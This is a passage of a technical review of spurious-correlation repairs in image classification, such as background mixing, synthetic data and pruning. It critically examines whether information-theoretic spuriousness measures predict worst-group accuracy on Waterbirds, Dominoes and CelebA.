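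Mixing across classes can also compensate for a missing group. Xue and colleagues removed every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people from a simplified version of CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 17.9% with ordinary training, 18.2% with last-layer retraining and 62.8% with DISPEL.

### Wrong masks

If the mask selects the background instead of the object, mixing trains the model to rely more on the background. For example, mixing can put a bird from another photograph into the forest from a landbird photograph and label the result "landbird". In the supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose*, inverting the masks on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy on the validation set from 88.4% to 22.6%, and average accuracy from 93.1% to 63.2%. On Dominoes, the original masks were wrong, and inverting them raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 89.2%.

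An error this large is easy to notice if the validation set includes minority groups. If every validation image had its usual background, the wrong masks might even appear to work better than the correct ones.

Roder and Schweighofer found that generous masks, which included every patch with even one pixel of bird, lowered worst-group accuracy a little, while tight masks, which included only patches entirely filled by the bird, lowered it a lot. A generous mask includes a rim of the old background, whereas a tight mask cuts off the bird's outline and leaves bits of the bird behind, so a "background" taken from a waterbird photograph may still contain a beak or a foot. Very coarse grids, with only 4 or 8 patches per side, also lowered worst-group accuracy substantially.

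Also, masks taken from attribution maps are least reliable for high-loss images, because the network may be relying on an irrelevant part of the image. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues warn that combinations made from such images can end up with the wrong label, so they use only low-loss images.

### Edges and artefacts that reveal the class

Pasting leaves traces, such as a rough outline or mismatched lighting. These are harmless if every image has them to the same degree, but not if only some images are pasted. In the earlier example with $q = 0.5$, the background type alone gives no information about the label. But if we leave the unswapped photographs untouched, only the swapped ones have rough edges. The background then matches the label in 95% of images with clean edges and 5% of images with rough edges, so a network that detects the edges can combine them with the background to recover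 the full 0.71 bits.

All of this information is synergistic. Neither the edges nor the background predicts the label alone, so the information computed from the group table and the background's unique information are both zero. The method fails at test time because ordinary photographs have clean edges, which lead the network to apply the rule it learned for clean edges and rely on the background as before.

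The remedy is to paste every object onto a new background, even when the type of background stays the same. For testing, Xiao and colleagues made a set in which each object is pasted onto a background from another image of its own class. These images have the same rough edges and remnants of the old surroundings as those in the set with random backgrounds, so comparing the two sets isolates the effect of the background. Rough edges cause little trouble in Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues made every image in it by pasting.

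Generated images raise the same problem in a stronger form. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) points out that adding synthetic images to real ones introduces a new bias, because a network can learn one relationship between background and class for real images and another for synthetic ones. Suppose we have 100 real images of each class, 95 of them with the usual background, and we generate 90 more of each class with the unusual one. Every class now has 95 images on each background, so the groups are balanced. But if a network can distinguish real from generated images, that distinction and the background together give it 0.85 bits about the label, more than the 0.71 bits the background gave in the original data.

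Their solution is to keep the two kinds of image apart by training the network first on a balanced synthetic set and then fine-tuning it on real images, either in the ordinary way or with a method such as group DRO. DDB and SAGE both train on real and generated images together, so they could have the same problem. Their gains suggest that the problem did not cancel the benefit, but neither set of results shows how much it reduced accuracy.

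Tools for removing objects can also leak information. Xiao and colleagues chose not to fill the holes in their backgrounds with a neural network, because it might have learned that insects often sit on flowers and added an insect to the gap.

### Training images unlike the test images

A waterbird pasted into the middle of a bamboo forest may float in the air or be far too large for the trees. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method doesn't consider whether an object fits its surroundings. Unlike ordinary photographs, concatenated backgrounds have a seam down the middle, and summed backgrounds are partly transparent. A network that adapts to such images may do worse on real ones, even though it has stopped relying on backgrounds. Its accuracy on unaltered images would then be low in all groups, including the majority groups. High accuracy on held-out mixed images would not rule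 out this problem.

The difference between composite images and real photographs seems to matter little on Waterbirds, because its test images are also made by pasting birds onto scenes. A training image with a randomly swapped background therefore looks much like a test image, which makes Waterbirds an easy test of background mixing. Xiao and colleagues' experiment, in which accuracy on the original photographs fell, is a better guide to what may happen on other datasets, although part of that fall comes from losing useful evidence in the background.

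Adding images without controlling their backgrounds can also lower worst-group accuracy. Luo and colleagues doubled the Waterbirds training set using an unmodified generator and the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%, though this too was a single run. Roder and Schweighofer combined random colour changes with mixup and CutMix, which blend or patch together whole images without regard to their content. With the minority images removed, this combination lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect it made the network rely more on backgrounds. One possible reason is that CutMix weights the two images' labels by the area each image occupies, and most of that area is background.

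### Generated objects with the wrong label

A generator prompted to turn a landbird into a waterbird may paint something else or hardly change the bird. The image then enters the training set with the wrong label. DDB filters out such images with two tests that use the ordinarily trained classifier. The classifier must give the image a lower score for its old class than it gives a typical member of that class, and the repainted area must contribute enough to the prediction of the new class.

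The filter removes a large share of the images. On Waterbirds it rejected 41% of the repainted landbirds and 35% of the repainted waterbirds. On MetaShift it rejected 75% of the dogs that were supposed to become cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing. On CelebA it rejected 43% of the repainted blond people and apparently 62% of the others. (The DDB paper's pruning results list 120,000 non-blond images, but its group counts add up to 12,000.) Without the filter, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA, and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift. So mislabelled images did some harm, but less than one might expect from the rejection rates.

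Using the biased classifier to filter repainted images is questionable. If the classifier relies mainly on the background, even a perfect repainting will hardly change its prediction, so the filter will discard the images that would be most useful for training a new classifier. A person could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of both accepted and rejected images.

### Features that cannot be cut out

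Background mixing assumes that the spurious feature occupies its own part of the image, but in CelebA the spurious feature is gender, which affects the face, the clothes and the hair itself. Hair colour also correlates with other features of the hair. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* reports that about 46% of blond people in the dataset have wavy hair, compared with 29% of everyone else, and that 0.6% are bald or wearing a hat, compared with 8.2% of the others. Pasting the hair onto another face would bring these associations with it.

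Inverting the masks made almost no difference on CelebA (84.6% and 83.9% worst-group accuracy on the validation set), so neither version separated the hair cleanly from the rest. *Decompose-and-Compose* reached 81.9% on the test set, compared with 88.3% for last-layer retraining. Generators do somewhat better because they can repaint hair in place, but they may have learned the same associations from their own training data.

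An object's size may correlate with its class even when the background is blank. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against plain black, then tested it on backgrounds with the objects removed. It scored about 23%, twice the accuracy of random guessing, which they attribute to the visible size of the removed area.

When the spurious feature can't be separated in the image, mixing internal features may still be possible. DISPEL reached 88.5% on CelebA this way, without cutting anything out. However, it needs some examples with known groups, which background mixing can otherwise do without.

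## Whether a lower measure goes with higher worst-group accuracy

Within one dataset, breaking the link between background and label usually goes with higher worst-group accuracy, as long as the training procedure stays the same. The evidence for a more precise relationship is weak. Halder and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024, and their estimates poorly predict which of two repairs works better or which of two datasets will be harder for a network.

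### The 2024 experiments

Halder and colleagues used Waterbirds and two versions of Dominoes, in which each image shows a handwritten digit above a car or truck. In Dominoes 1.0, the digit matches the vehicle (0 for cars, 1 for trucks) in 75% of the 10,000 training images. In Dominoes 2.0, it matches in 77% of 7,750 images, but the exceptions are split unevenly between 500 cars with a 1 and 1,250 trucks with a 0.

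The researchers prepared four versions of each dataset. The unbalanced version is the original training set, and the balanced version samples from all four groups equally often. The addition and concatenation versions mix both kinds of background, or both digits, into every image. For each version, the researchers estimated how much information about the label is unique to the background or digit. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and tested it on unmodified images.

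| Dataset | Version | Unique background information | Reported worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Unbalanced | 0.166927 bits | 29.75% | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 0.000127 bits | 86.60% | 1.3 |
| Waterbirds | Addition | 0.000096 bits | 89.88% | 1.2 |
| Waterbirds | Concatenation | 0.000069 bits | 92.99% | 1.0 |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Unbalanced | 0.172779 bits | 90.73% | 0.9 |
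| Dominoes 1.0 | Balanced | 0.000213 bits | 91.42% | 0.9 |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Addition | 0.000036 bits | 94.67% | 0.7 |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Concatenation | 0.000006 bits | 96.45% | 0.6 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Unbalanced | 0.561870 bits | 79.79% | 1.8 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Balanced | 0.246192 bits | 86.94% | 1.5 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Addition | 0.000014 bits | 85.51% | 1.6 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Concatenation | 0.000003 bits | 87.35% | 1.5 |

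The standard errors are in percentage points and reflect only the number of test images, which is 642 for Waterbirds, 1,014 for Dominoes 1.0 and 490 for Dominoes 2.0.

If we compare the four versions of each dataset in pairs, the version with less unique information has the higher worst-group accuracy in 17 of 18 pairs. But nine of those pairs compare an unbalanced dataset with a repaired one, and almost any theory of spurious correlations predicts that the repaired one will do better. The other nine compare one repair with another. The version with less unique information has the higher accuracy in eight of them, though the differences in information are often tiny.

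The three repaired versions of Waterbirds, for example, measure between 0.000069 and 0.000127 bits. With two equally common labels, those values correspond to a background that matches the label in 50.5% and 50.7% of images, respectively. A difference this small is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.4 points in accuracy. A likelier cause is the number of different waterbirds that appear with land behind them in the training images. The balanced version repeatedly draws the same 56, while mixing gives all 1,113 a background that includes land.

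Estimates this small are also hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the estimator sorted the backgrounds of 4,795 images into only two clusters, chance alone would make the clusters appear to carry about 0.00015 bits about the label, which is more than the unique information in any of the three repaired versions.

### Two places where the relation breaks

In Dominoes 2.0, the balanced version has 0.246 bits of unique information and the addition version has 0.000014, which is more than 17,000 times less. Yet accuracy was 86.94% for the balanced version and 85.51% for addition. The gap amounts to seven test images out of 490, and the standard error of the difference is

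$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8694 \times 0.1306}{490} + \frac{0.8551 \times 0.1449}{490}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. A gap of 1.4 points is well within this, so we can't conclude that addition did any harm. But a far lower measure brought no detectable gain.

Dominoes 1.0 is a more troubling case because the measure did not track whatever improved accuracy. Balancing removed 99.9% of the estimated unique information, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points (seven images out of 1,014), with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Concatenation did 5 points better than balancing, a gap of nearly five standard errors, even though balancing had left almost no unique information to remove.

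These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, which Halder and colleagues do not report. They may also slightly overstate the error from the test set, since every network was tested on the same images. On Waterbirds, addition scored 3.3 points higher than balancing, and concatenation scored 3.1 points higher than addition. Each difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive, but Luo and colleagues saw the results of ordinary training vary by about 4 points from one run to the next on the same dataset.

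Addition and concatenation are two different operations, and neither comes in degrees, although Halder and colleagues present them as "varying levels of background mixing". Their plotted trend therefore has three points per dataset, one of which is the unbalanced version. A better test would replace 10%, 25% or 50% of backgrounds with the opposite type, train several networks at each level, and plot worst-group accuracy against the measure.

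### Which accuracy the experiments report

Halder and colleagues define worst-group accuracy as accuracy on the group with the fewest training images. That group is waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and cars with a 1 in Dominoes 2.0. In Dominoes 1.0, two groups tie for the fewest, so they average the two groups' accuracies.

After a repair, the true worst-group accuracy may be lower than these figures. For example, if concatenation raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 92.99% but left landbirds on water at 90%, its true worst-group accuracy would be 90%, about the same as addition's. The gaps between repairs are small enough that such a difference could change their ranking.

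The unbalanced Waterbirds result of 29.75% is also strangely low, since most studies get between 60% and 75% with ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer got 33.4% after removing every minority image from the training set, so this network did slightly worse even though it was trained with some minority images. One possible cause is slow training, since Halder and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001. A network that hasn't fully fitted its training data tends to do worst on the rare groups.

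The low starting accuracy makes the relation look steeper than it would in most other studies. If ordinary training had scored 74%, balancing would have raised accuracy by about 13 points instead of 57. Accuracy would still have risen, but these figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much accuracy a given reduction in bits would add.

Halder and colleagues also made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction. In their examples, the highlighted area is mostly background for the network trained on unbalanced data, and mostly the bird or vehicle for the one trained on balanced data. In one example from the balanced data, the map highlights nothing. The maps fit the accuracy results, but a few chosen images can't show how often the networks follow this pattern.

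### Checking the estimates against the group sizes

The published estimates can be checked because they include all four parts of the information. The redundant information plus the information unique to the background must equal the total information the background carries about the label. If only the type of background or digit is related to the label, the group sizes determine this total exactly.

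For Dominoes 1.0 the calculation is short. The classes are equally large and the digit is misleading in a quarter of images, so the digit carries

$$I(Y;B) = 1 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 = 0.189 \text{ bits}$$

Dominoes 2.0 takes another step, because its classes and digits are uneven. There are 3,500 cars and 4,250 trucks, which gives the label an entropy of 0.993 bits. Of the 4,250 images with a 0, 29.4% show trucks, which leaves 0.874 bits of uncertainty. Of the 3,500 with a 1, 14.3% show cars, which leaves 0.592 bits. The digit therefore carries

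$$I(Y;B) = 0.9932 - \left(\frac{4250}{7750} \times 0.8740 + \frac{3500}{7750} \times 0.5917\right) = 0.247 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares these values with the estimates. For the same check on the core feature, the bird or vehicle, the last two columns show the sum of its unique information and the redundant information. This sum should equal the entropy of the label if every bird and vehicle is recognisable.

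| Dataset | Background: from group sizes | Background: estimated | Bird or vehicle: if recognisable | Bird or vehicle: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unbalanced | 0.538 | 0.173 | 0.782 | 0.006 |
| Waterbirds, balanced | 0 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Dominoes 1.0, unbalanced | 0.189 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Dominoes 1.0, balanced | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Dominoes 2.0, unbalanced | 0.247 | 0.591 | 0.993 | 0.029 |
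| Dominoes 2.0, balanced | 0 | 0.261 | 1 | 0.015 |

The estimator works almost perfectly on the digits in Dominoes 1.0. On Waterbirds, it recovers about a third of the information in the backgrounds, which is unsurprising because land and water scenes vary far more than handwritten zeros and ones.

The figures for Dominoes 2.0 can't be right as they stand. The estimate for the unbalanced version is more than twice the information the digit can give about the vehicle, and the estimate for the balanced version is 0.261 bits when it should be close to zero. Counting noise is far too small to explain either error. The balanced figure is close to the 0.247 bits that the published group sizes imply for the unbalanced version, so the estimates may come from datasets whose group sizes differ from the published ones. The digit images could also reveal the vehicle through something other than the digit,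 for instance if cars and trucks were paired with zeros from different sets of handwriting.

Either way, the Dominoes 2.0 counterexample is weaker than it looked. If the balanced version has no information in its digits, then the measure is about zero for all three repairs, and it's unsurprising that their accuracies are within 2 points of each other. The Dominoes 1.0 counterexample still holds, because there the estimates match the group sizes.

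### The bird is missing from the estimate

The last column of the table is the most damaging because it shows that the clusters hold very little of the information a recognisable object would provide. The bird clusters in the unbalanced Waterbirds set hold 0.0057 of a possible 0.782 bits, or 0.7%. The vehicle clusters in Dominoes 1.0 hold 0.015 bits out of 1, which is about as much information as an observer would have if they named the vehicle correctly 57% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

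With clusters this poor, nearly all the background information counts as unique. In the estimates for the unbalanced data, the unique part is 97% of all background information on Waterbirds, 92% on Dominoes 1.0 and 95% on Dominoes 2.0. Halder and colleagues were therefore comparing accuracy with something close to plain mutual information, with extra error from the clustering.

A better estimator would make the relation disappear. In Dominoes 1.0 the digit matches the vehicle 75% of the time. If the vehicle could be identified correctly in 75% of images of each class with an improved autoencoder, then by Blackwell's condition one could simulate the digit from the vehicle clusters alone. The digit's unique information would fall from 0.173 bits to zero, even though the images, the network and its accuracy were unchanged.

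There is further evidence that the clusters are unstable. Mixing the digits leaves the vehicles alone, so the information in the vehicle clusters should stay constant across the unbalanced, addition and concatenation versions. On Dominoes 2.0 it goes from 0.029 to 0.043 to 0.048 bits. Unless Halder and colleagues picked new vehicles for the mixed versions, the estimate moved by up to 0.018 bits for no reason in the data. The difference in unique information that puts concatenation ahead of addition on the same dataset is 0.00001 bits. (On Waterbirds the information in the bird clusters stays at 0.0057 bits in all three versions, as it should.)

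The simple group table, which needs no autoencoder, does better than the estimated unique information on one comparison. Exact mutual information is 0.538 bits for Waterbirds, 0.247 for Dominoes 2.0 and 0.189 for Dominoes 1.0, the three unbalanced datasets. Their reported accuracies rise as mutual information falls, as predicted, from 29.75% to 79.79% to 90.73%. The estimated unique information is highest for Dominoes 2.0 by a wide margin, and nearly equal for Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0, although their accuracies differ by 61 points. This is weak evidence for the group table, because three datasets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

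### Comparing levels within a dataset, and comparing datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to a graded test by using training sets in which the background agreed with the label in 50%, 95% and 100% of images. If the class proportions stayed the same, the mutual information was 0, 0.54 and 0.78 bits, respectively. Worst-group accuracy fell with each increase, which is sense (a) of the trade-off.

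The relation is far from linear, however. Worst-group accuracy fell 18 points over the first 0.54 bits and 35 points over the last 0.24 bits, more than four times as much per bit. The last few mismatched images contribute little to mutual information, which is an average, but they are the only images on which relying on the background hurts the network.

Comparisons between datasets give less support for the link, even when the measure is plain mutual information. Gender in CelebA carries 0.084 bits about hair colour, less than a sixth of what the background carries about bird type in Waterbirds. Yet under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds, by 29 points for Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' networks and by about 6 points even for Idrissi and colleagues' heavily tuned networks.

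Part of the reason may be that hair colour has many borderline cases. Gender helps a network classify hair that could be blond or light brown, because only about 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Landbirds and waterbirds may look alike too, but a pretrained network has already learned a lot about birds.

In 2025, Halder et al. observed agreement between their new measure and worst-group accuracy on six datasets. This agreement could hold within each dataset, so that repairing a dataset lowers the measure and raises accuracy, or between datasets, so that a network does better on datasets with a lower measure. The 2024 results support the first interpretation and contradict the second.

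Six datasets are enough for a reasonable first test of the stronger claim, provided the training settings are comparable across them. If the measure and accuracy were unrelated, the chance that all six would fall in the predicted order would be 1 in 720. The 2025 measure depends on estimates of the same four parts, so the check against group sizes applies to it too. In particular, the information in the core clusters should be close to the entropy of the label wherever a person could easily name the object. The code is public, so other researchers can run this check on every dataset.

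Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They described each dataset by how strongly the label depends on an attribute such as the background, and by how uneven the classes and attributes are. Existing methods improved on ordinary training mainly where the problem was a spurious correlation or uneven classes, and did little where some attributes were rare or absent from the training data.

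Mutual information covers only one of these problems, so a network trained on a dataset with no spurious information can still have poor worst-group accuracy. Suppose 1% of the photographs in each class show a night scene. The mutual information between night and the label is then zero. But a network trained on few dark photographs may still do badly on them, and the worst group could well be a night-time one.

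The results in *Change is Hard* also vary greatly by dataset. Last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds but second from last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. Testing a repair only on Waterbirds would therefore have shown little about how well it works on NICO++.

### Why bits need not predict behaviour

Dominoes comes from an experiment that shows a measure in bits can fail badly. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks so that either half of the image alone determined the label. A network could use the digit, the vehicle or both. To find out which it used, they scrambled one half at a time in the test images, so that half was no longer related to the label.

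The networks did as well as before when the vehicles were scrambled, but only about as well as guessing when the digits were. They had learned to rely entirely on the digit, which is much simpler to recognise, even though the vehicle predicted the label just as well.

Both halves of an image carry the same one bit about the label, so if the task is to name the vehicle, the digit's unique information is zero. Yet a network that follows only the digit gets every mismatched image wrong and has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Here the lowest possible unique information goes with the lowest possible worst-group accuracy, which is the reverse of the relation that Halder and colleagues propose.

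Plain mutual information does better here, since it takes its highest possible value of one bit. But it would still be one bit if we called the digit the core feature and the vehicle the spurious one, because the vehicle also carries one bit. The same networks use only the digit, so their worst-group accuracy would go from about 0% to about 100%, even though the dataset and the mutual information are unchanged.

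Shah and colleagues call this preference for easily learned features simplicity bias. It also suggests why Halder and colleagues' networks did so well on the unbalanced Dominoes sets. In Dominoes 1.0 the digit indicates the wrong class in a quarter of the training images, so a network that uses only the digit gets 2,500 of them wrong and must learn to recognise the vehicle to classify them correctly. Their ResNet-50 was also pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cars and trucks, so it may have recognised vehicles almost as readily as digits.

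*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, provides more systematic evidence from experiments on availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature. When the core feature predicted the label better but the spurious feature was easier to extract, linear models relied on each about as much as an ideal classifier would. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units made the models rely too heavily on the easier feature. Changing the availability of features in more natural images could also increase this bias.

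How much a network relies on the spurious feature thus depends on its architecture as well as the training method, and a measure of the dataset reflects neither.

Variation within the spurious feature matters too. SPARE is a method for finding and rebalancing spurious groups early in training. According to its abstract in Paper Digest, the theory behind it shows that a spurious feature with little noise relative to its signal almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples. For example, two versions of Waterbirds could have the same group sizes, but one could use a single photograph of a lake and a single photograph of a forest, while the other uses thousands of different scenes. The background type would carry 0.538 bits in both, but it should be much easier to learn from the single photographs.

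Bits also don't capture when in training a network learns the spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues built two versions of their SpuCoSun dataset, one in which networks learn this feature early and one in which they learn it later. Methods that infer groups from a network's behaviour struggled to find the right groups when networks learned the feature later. Availability may therefore affect which repairs are possible, as well as how much harm the spurious feature does.

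One could measure availability by training a small network briefly and checking which feature it learns first. This might predict worst-group accuracy better than any measure in bits. But the result would depend on the network, and a spuriousness measure is appealing partly because it doesn't require training a classifier.

### Small changes to the data with large effects

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) changed a dataset only slightly. Most studies use data in which the spurious feature appears in nearly every image of a class. Mulchandani and Kim also studied data in which as few as 10% of samples contain the feature, making it much harder to notice. They found that networks learned to rely on the feature mainly because of a small number of hard examples. In some cases, removing a tenth of the samples with the feature, or 1% of the whole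 training set, made the network much less reliant on it.

For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 chest X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, and a metal token appears in 1,000 of the pneumonia images and in no others. The mutual information between the token and the diagnosis is then 0.108 bits. Removing 100 of the images with a token lowers it by about 8%, to 0.099 bits.

A measure based on counts falls by the same amount whichever 100 images we remove, but the effect on the network depends on which ones we choose. If the pneumonia is obvious in those images, the network could classify them with little help from the token and will probably behave much as before. If the pneumonia is hard to see, the token may have been the easiest way to classify them correctly, so removing them takes away much of what would train the network to use it.

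The hard images are difficult to identify. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that the scores commonly used to rank training samples depend largely on the spurious features. On Waterbirds, for instance, if a network relies on backgrounds, these scores rank the 240 minority images as hardest. Removing those images would make the background predict the label perfectly and raise the mutual information to its maximum. The images worth removing are those whose core feature is hard to recognise and whose spurious feature predicts the correct label.

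The opposite approach is to keep the hard images and discard the easy ones. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that researchers train on in place of the whole. Selecting difficult samples tends to favour minority images, so some selection methods produced coresets with a lower bias level than the full dataset. But the lower bias level did not reliably make the trained networks more robust. Difficult images may also be blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so a coreset can have a weaker link between background and label and still be a poor set for learning about birds.

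## When removing spurious information costs accuracy

Removing spurious information usually raises worst-group accuracy, but it can also lower accuracy. The most common loss is in average accuracy, which is sense (c) of "trade-off". A loss in worst-group accuracy itself, sense (b), is rarer. Apart from repairs that discard too many images, the evidence for sense (b) comes mainly from theory and from cases where the classifier needs the removed feature to predict the label.

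### Average accuracy when the test data share the correlation

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common and 95% of them appear on their usual background. The bird is clearly visible in 80% of the photographs, and fog hides it completely in the rest. One classifier uses the bird when it is visible and the background when it is not. Another ignores the background and guesses when fog hides the bird.

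| Classifier | Usual background | Unusual background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background in fog | 100% | 80% | 99% |
| Ignores the background | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Ignoring the background raises worst-group accuracy by 10 points and lowers average accuracy by 9. Better training can't recover those 9 points, because the foggy photographs contain no other evidence of the label. The loss can be measured by conditional mutual information. Given the bird's appearance, the background adds 0.2 × 0.714 = 0.14 bits about the label, so the best achievable log loss is 0.14 bits higher without it. In Waterbirds, this value is zero if every bird is recognisable, so a perfect classifier would not need the background.

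Only some methods bring real classifiers fairly close to this on Waterbirds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports accuracy for all four groups. The background swaps in the table replace every training background at random and penalise the network if its prediction changes with the background. The weighted average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and the plain average by its share of the test set.

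| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Background swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 86.0 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.9 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Weighted average | 98.0 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| Plain average | 91.1 | 93.1 | 97.9 |

Last-layer retraining lowered accuracy on landbirds on land by 5.5 points. That group makes up 73% of the training set, so this drop alone lowers the weighted average by 4 points. If we keep the class proportions and vary only the share of birds on their usual background, ordinary training has a higher average than last-layer retraining when that share exceeds about 65%, and a higher average than background swaps when it exceeds about 94%.

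The accuracy lost with last-layer retraining more likely comes from fitting the final layer to only a few hundred validation images than from ignoring the background. When Alavi swapped the backgrounds of test images, 8.4% of the retrained network's predictions changed, compared with 1.5% for the network trained on swaps and 13.1% after ordinary training. The network trained on swaps relied less on backgrounds than the retrained one, yet had higher average accuracy.

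Accuracy falls more consistently on CelebA. The table also includes results from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Their method, SCER, penalises a classifier for using the directions in its internal features that separate images of the same class by background or gender. Each arrow in the table points from the result with ordinary training to the result with the remedy.

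| Dataset | Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Last-layer retraining | 95.6% → 91.1% | 44.8% → 89.9% | Alavi |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 95.6% → 92.6% | 44.8% → 87.6% | Alavi |
| CelebA | SCER | 95.1% → 92.7% | 62.6% → 91.4% | Park and colleagues |
| MetaShift | SCER | 91.3% → 91.6% | 82.6% → 86.7% | Park and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | SCER | 84.1% → 92.1% | 69.1% → 91.2% | Park and colleagues |

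All three remedies lowered average accuracy on CelebA, by 2.4 to 4.5 points. The test set has roughly the same mix of groups as the training set, so gender remains useful evidence about hair colour. Last-layer retraining lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3% for dark-haired men and from 96.2% to 89.9% for dark-haired women, but raised it for blond people of both sexes. If all four groups counted equally, the average would have risen from 81% to 92%. Sense (c) therefore holds on CelebA only for someone who expects blond men to stay rare.

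### Losses without any noise

In the fog example, the background has information that the bird lacks. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when it adds no information to the core features. They study linear regression with core features $z$, a target $y = \theta^{\top} z$ and a spurious feature $s = \beta^{\top} z$. The core features determine both $y$ and $s$ without noise.

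The accuracy loss comes from having fewer training examples than features, so that many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. The theory assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, as gradient descent does in linear models. Including $s$ changes which setting has the smallest sum.

Take three core features with

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

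and a single training example, $z = (1, 0, 0)$, for which $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without the spurious feature, the smallest solution is $\hat{y} = 2z_1$, with a sum of squares of 4. With it, the model can split the weight between $z_1$ and $s$, which gives $\hat{y} = z_1 + s$ and a sum of squares of only 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ gives

$$\hat{y} = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

The second model happens to have the right weight on $z_2$, although $z_2$ never varied in training. Its weight on $z_3$ is off by 4, compared with 2 for the model without $s$. Removing the spurious feature therefore hurts groups that differ mostly in $z_2$ and helps groups that differ mostly in $z_3$. If the two are uncorrelated, removal raises a group's error whenever the variance of $z_2$ is more than three times that of $z_3$. (Khani and Liang's text attaches the 3 to the other variance, but their general formula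 gives the version here.)

In general, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary. The model with the spurious feature gives it the weight

$$w = \frac{\theta^{\top}\Pi\beta}{1 + \beta^{\top}\Pi\beta}$$

and the expected squared errors on a test group are

$$\text{without } s:\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\theta^{\top}(I-\Pi)z\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{with } s:\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\theta - w\beta)^{\top}(I-\Pi)z\right)^2\right]$$

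Both models are exact in the directions covered by training. In the other directions, the model without $s$ predicts no change in the target, while the model with $s$ predicts that the target changes with the spurious feature to the same extent as in the covered directions. The model with $s$ is therefore more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower accuracy even in balanced data, where the label and the spurious feature are independent in both the training and test sets. They show that, for almost any list of labels and spurious values, one can choose core features that produce either effect. A spuriousness measure computed from the label and the spurious feature alone has the same value in both cases, so it can't predict whether removal will help or hurt.

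This shows that sense (b) can occur, since the group that loses accuracy may be the worst one. Its assumptions are restrictive, though. The core features must determine the spurious feature exactly, whereas in Waterbirds the background varies independently of the bird within each class. "Removing" here also means deleting one input from a regression, not rebalancing a set of photographs.

The experiments support sense (c) instead. Khani and Liang trained small networks on 1,000 labelled examples, with and without the spurious feature as an input, and averaged the results over 50 runs. In one task, the network predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and earrings were the spurious feature.

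| Group in CelebA | Share of data | With earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy for the worst group rose by 26 points and accuracy for people wearing both fell by 11. The pattern was the same with pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit usually matched the first. Accuracy on mismatched pairs rose from 53.4% to 64.1%, and the average fell from 92.7% to 92.1%.

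### When balancing leaves the causal link in place

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study when balancing data makes a classifier's accuracy independent of the correlation between the label and the spurious feature. They balance with the independence weights described earlier, or with subsampling that has the same effect. Whether balancing works depends on the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

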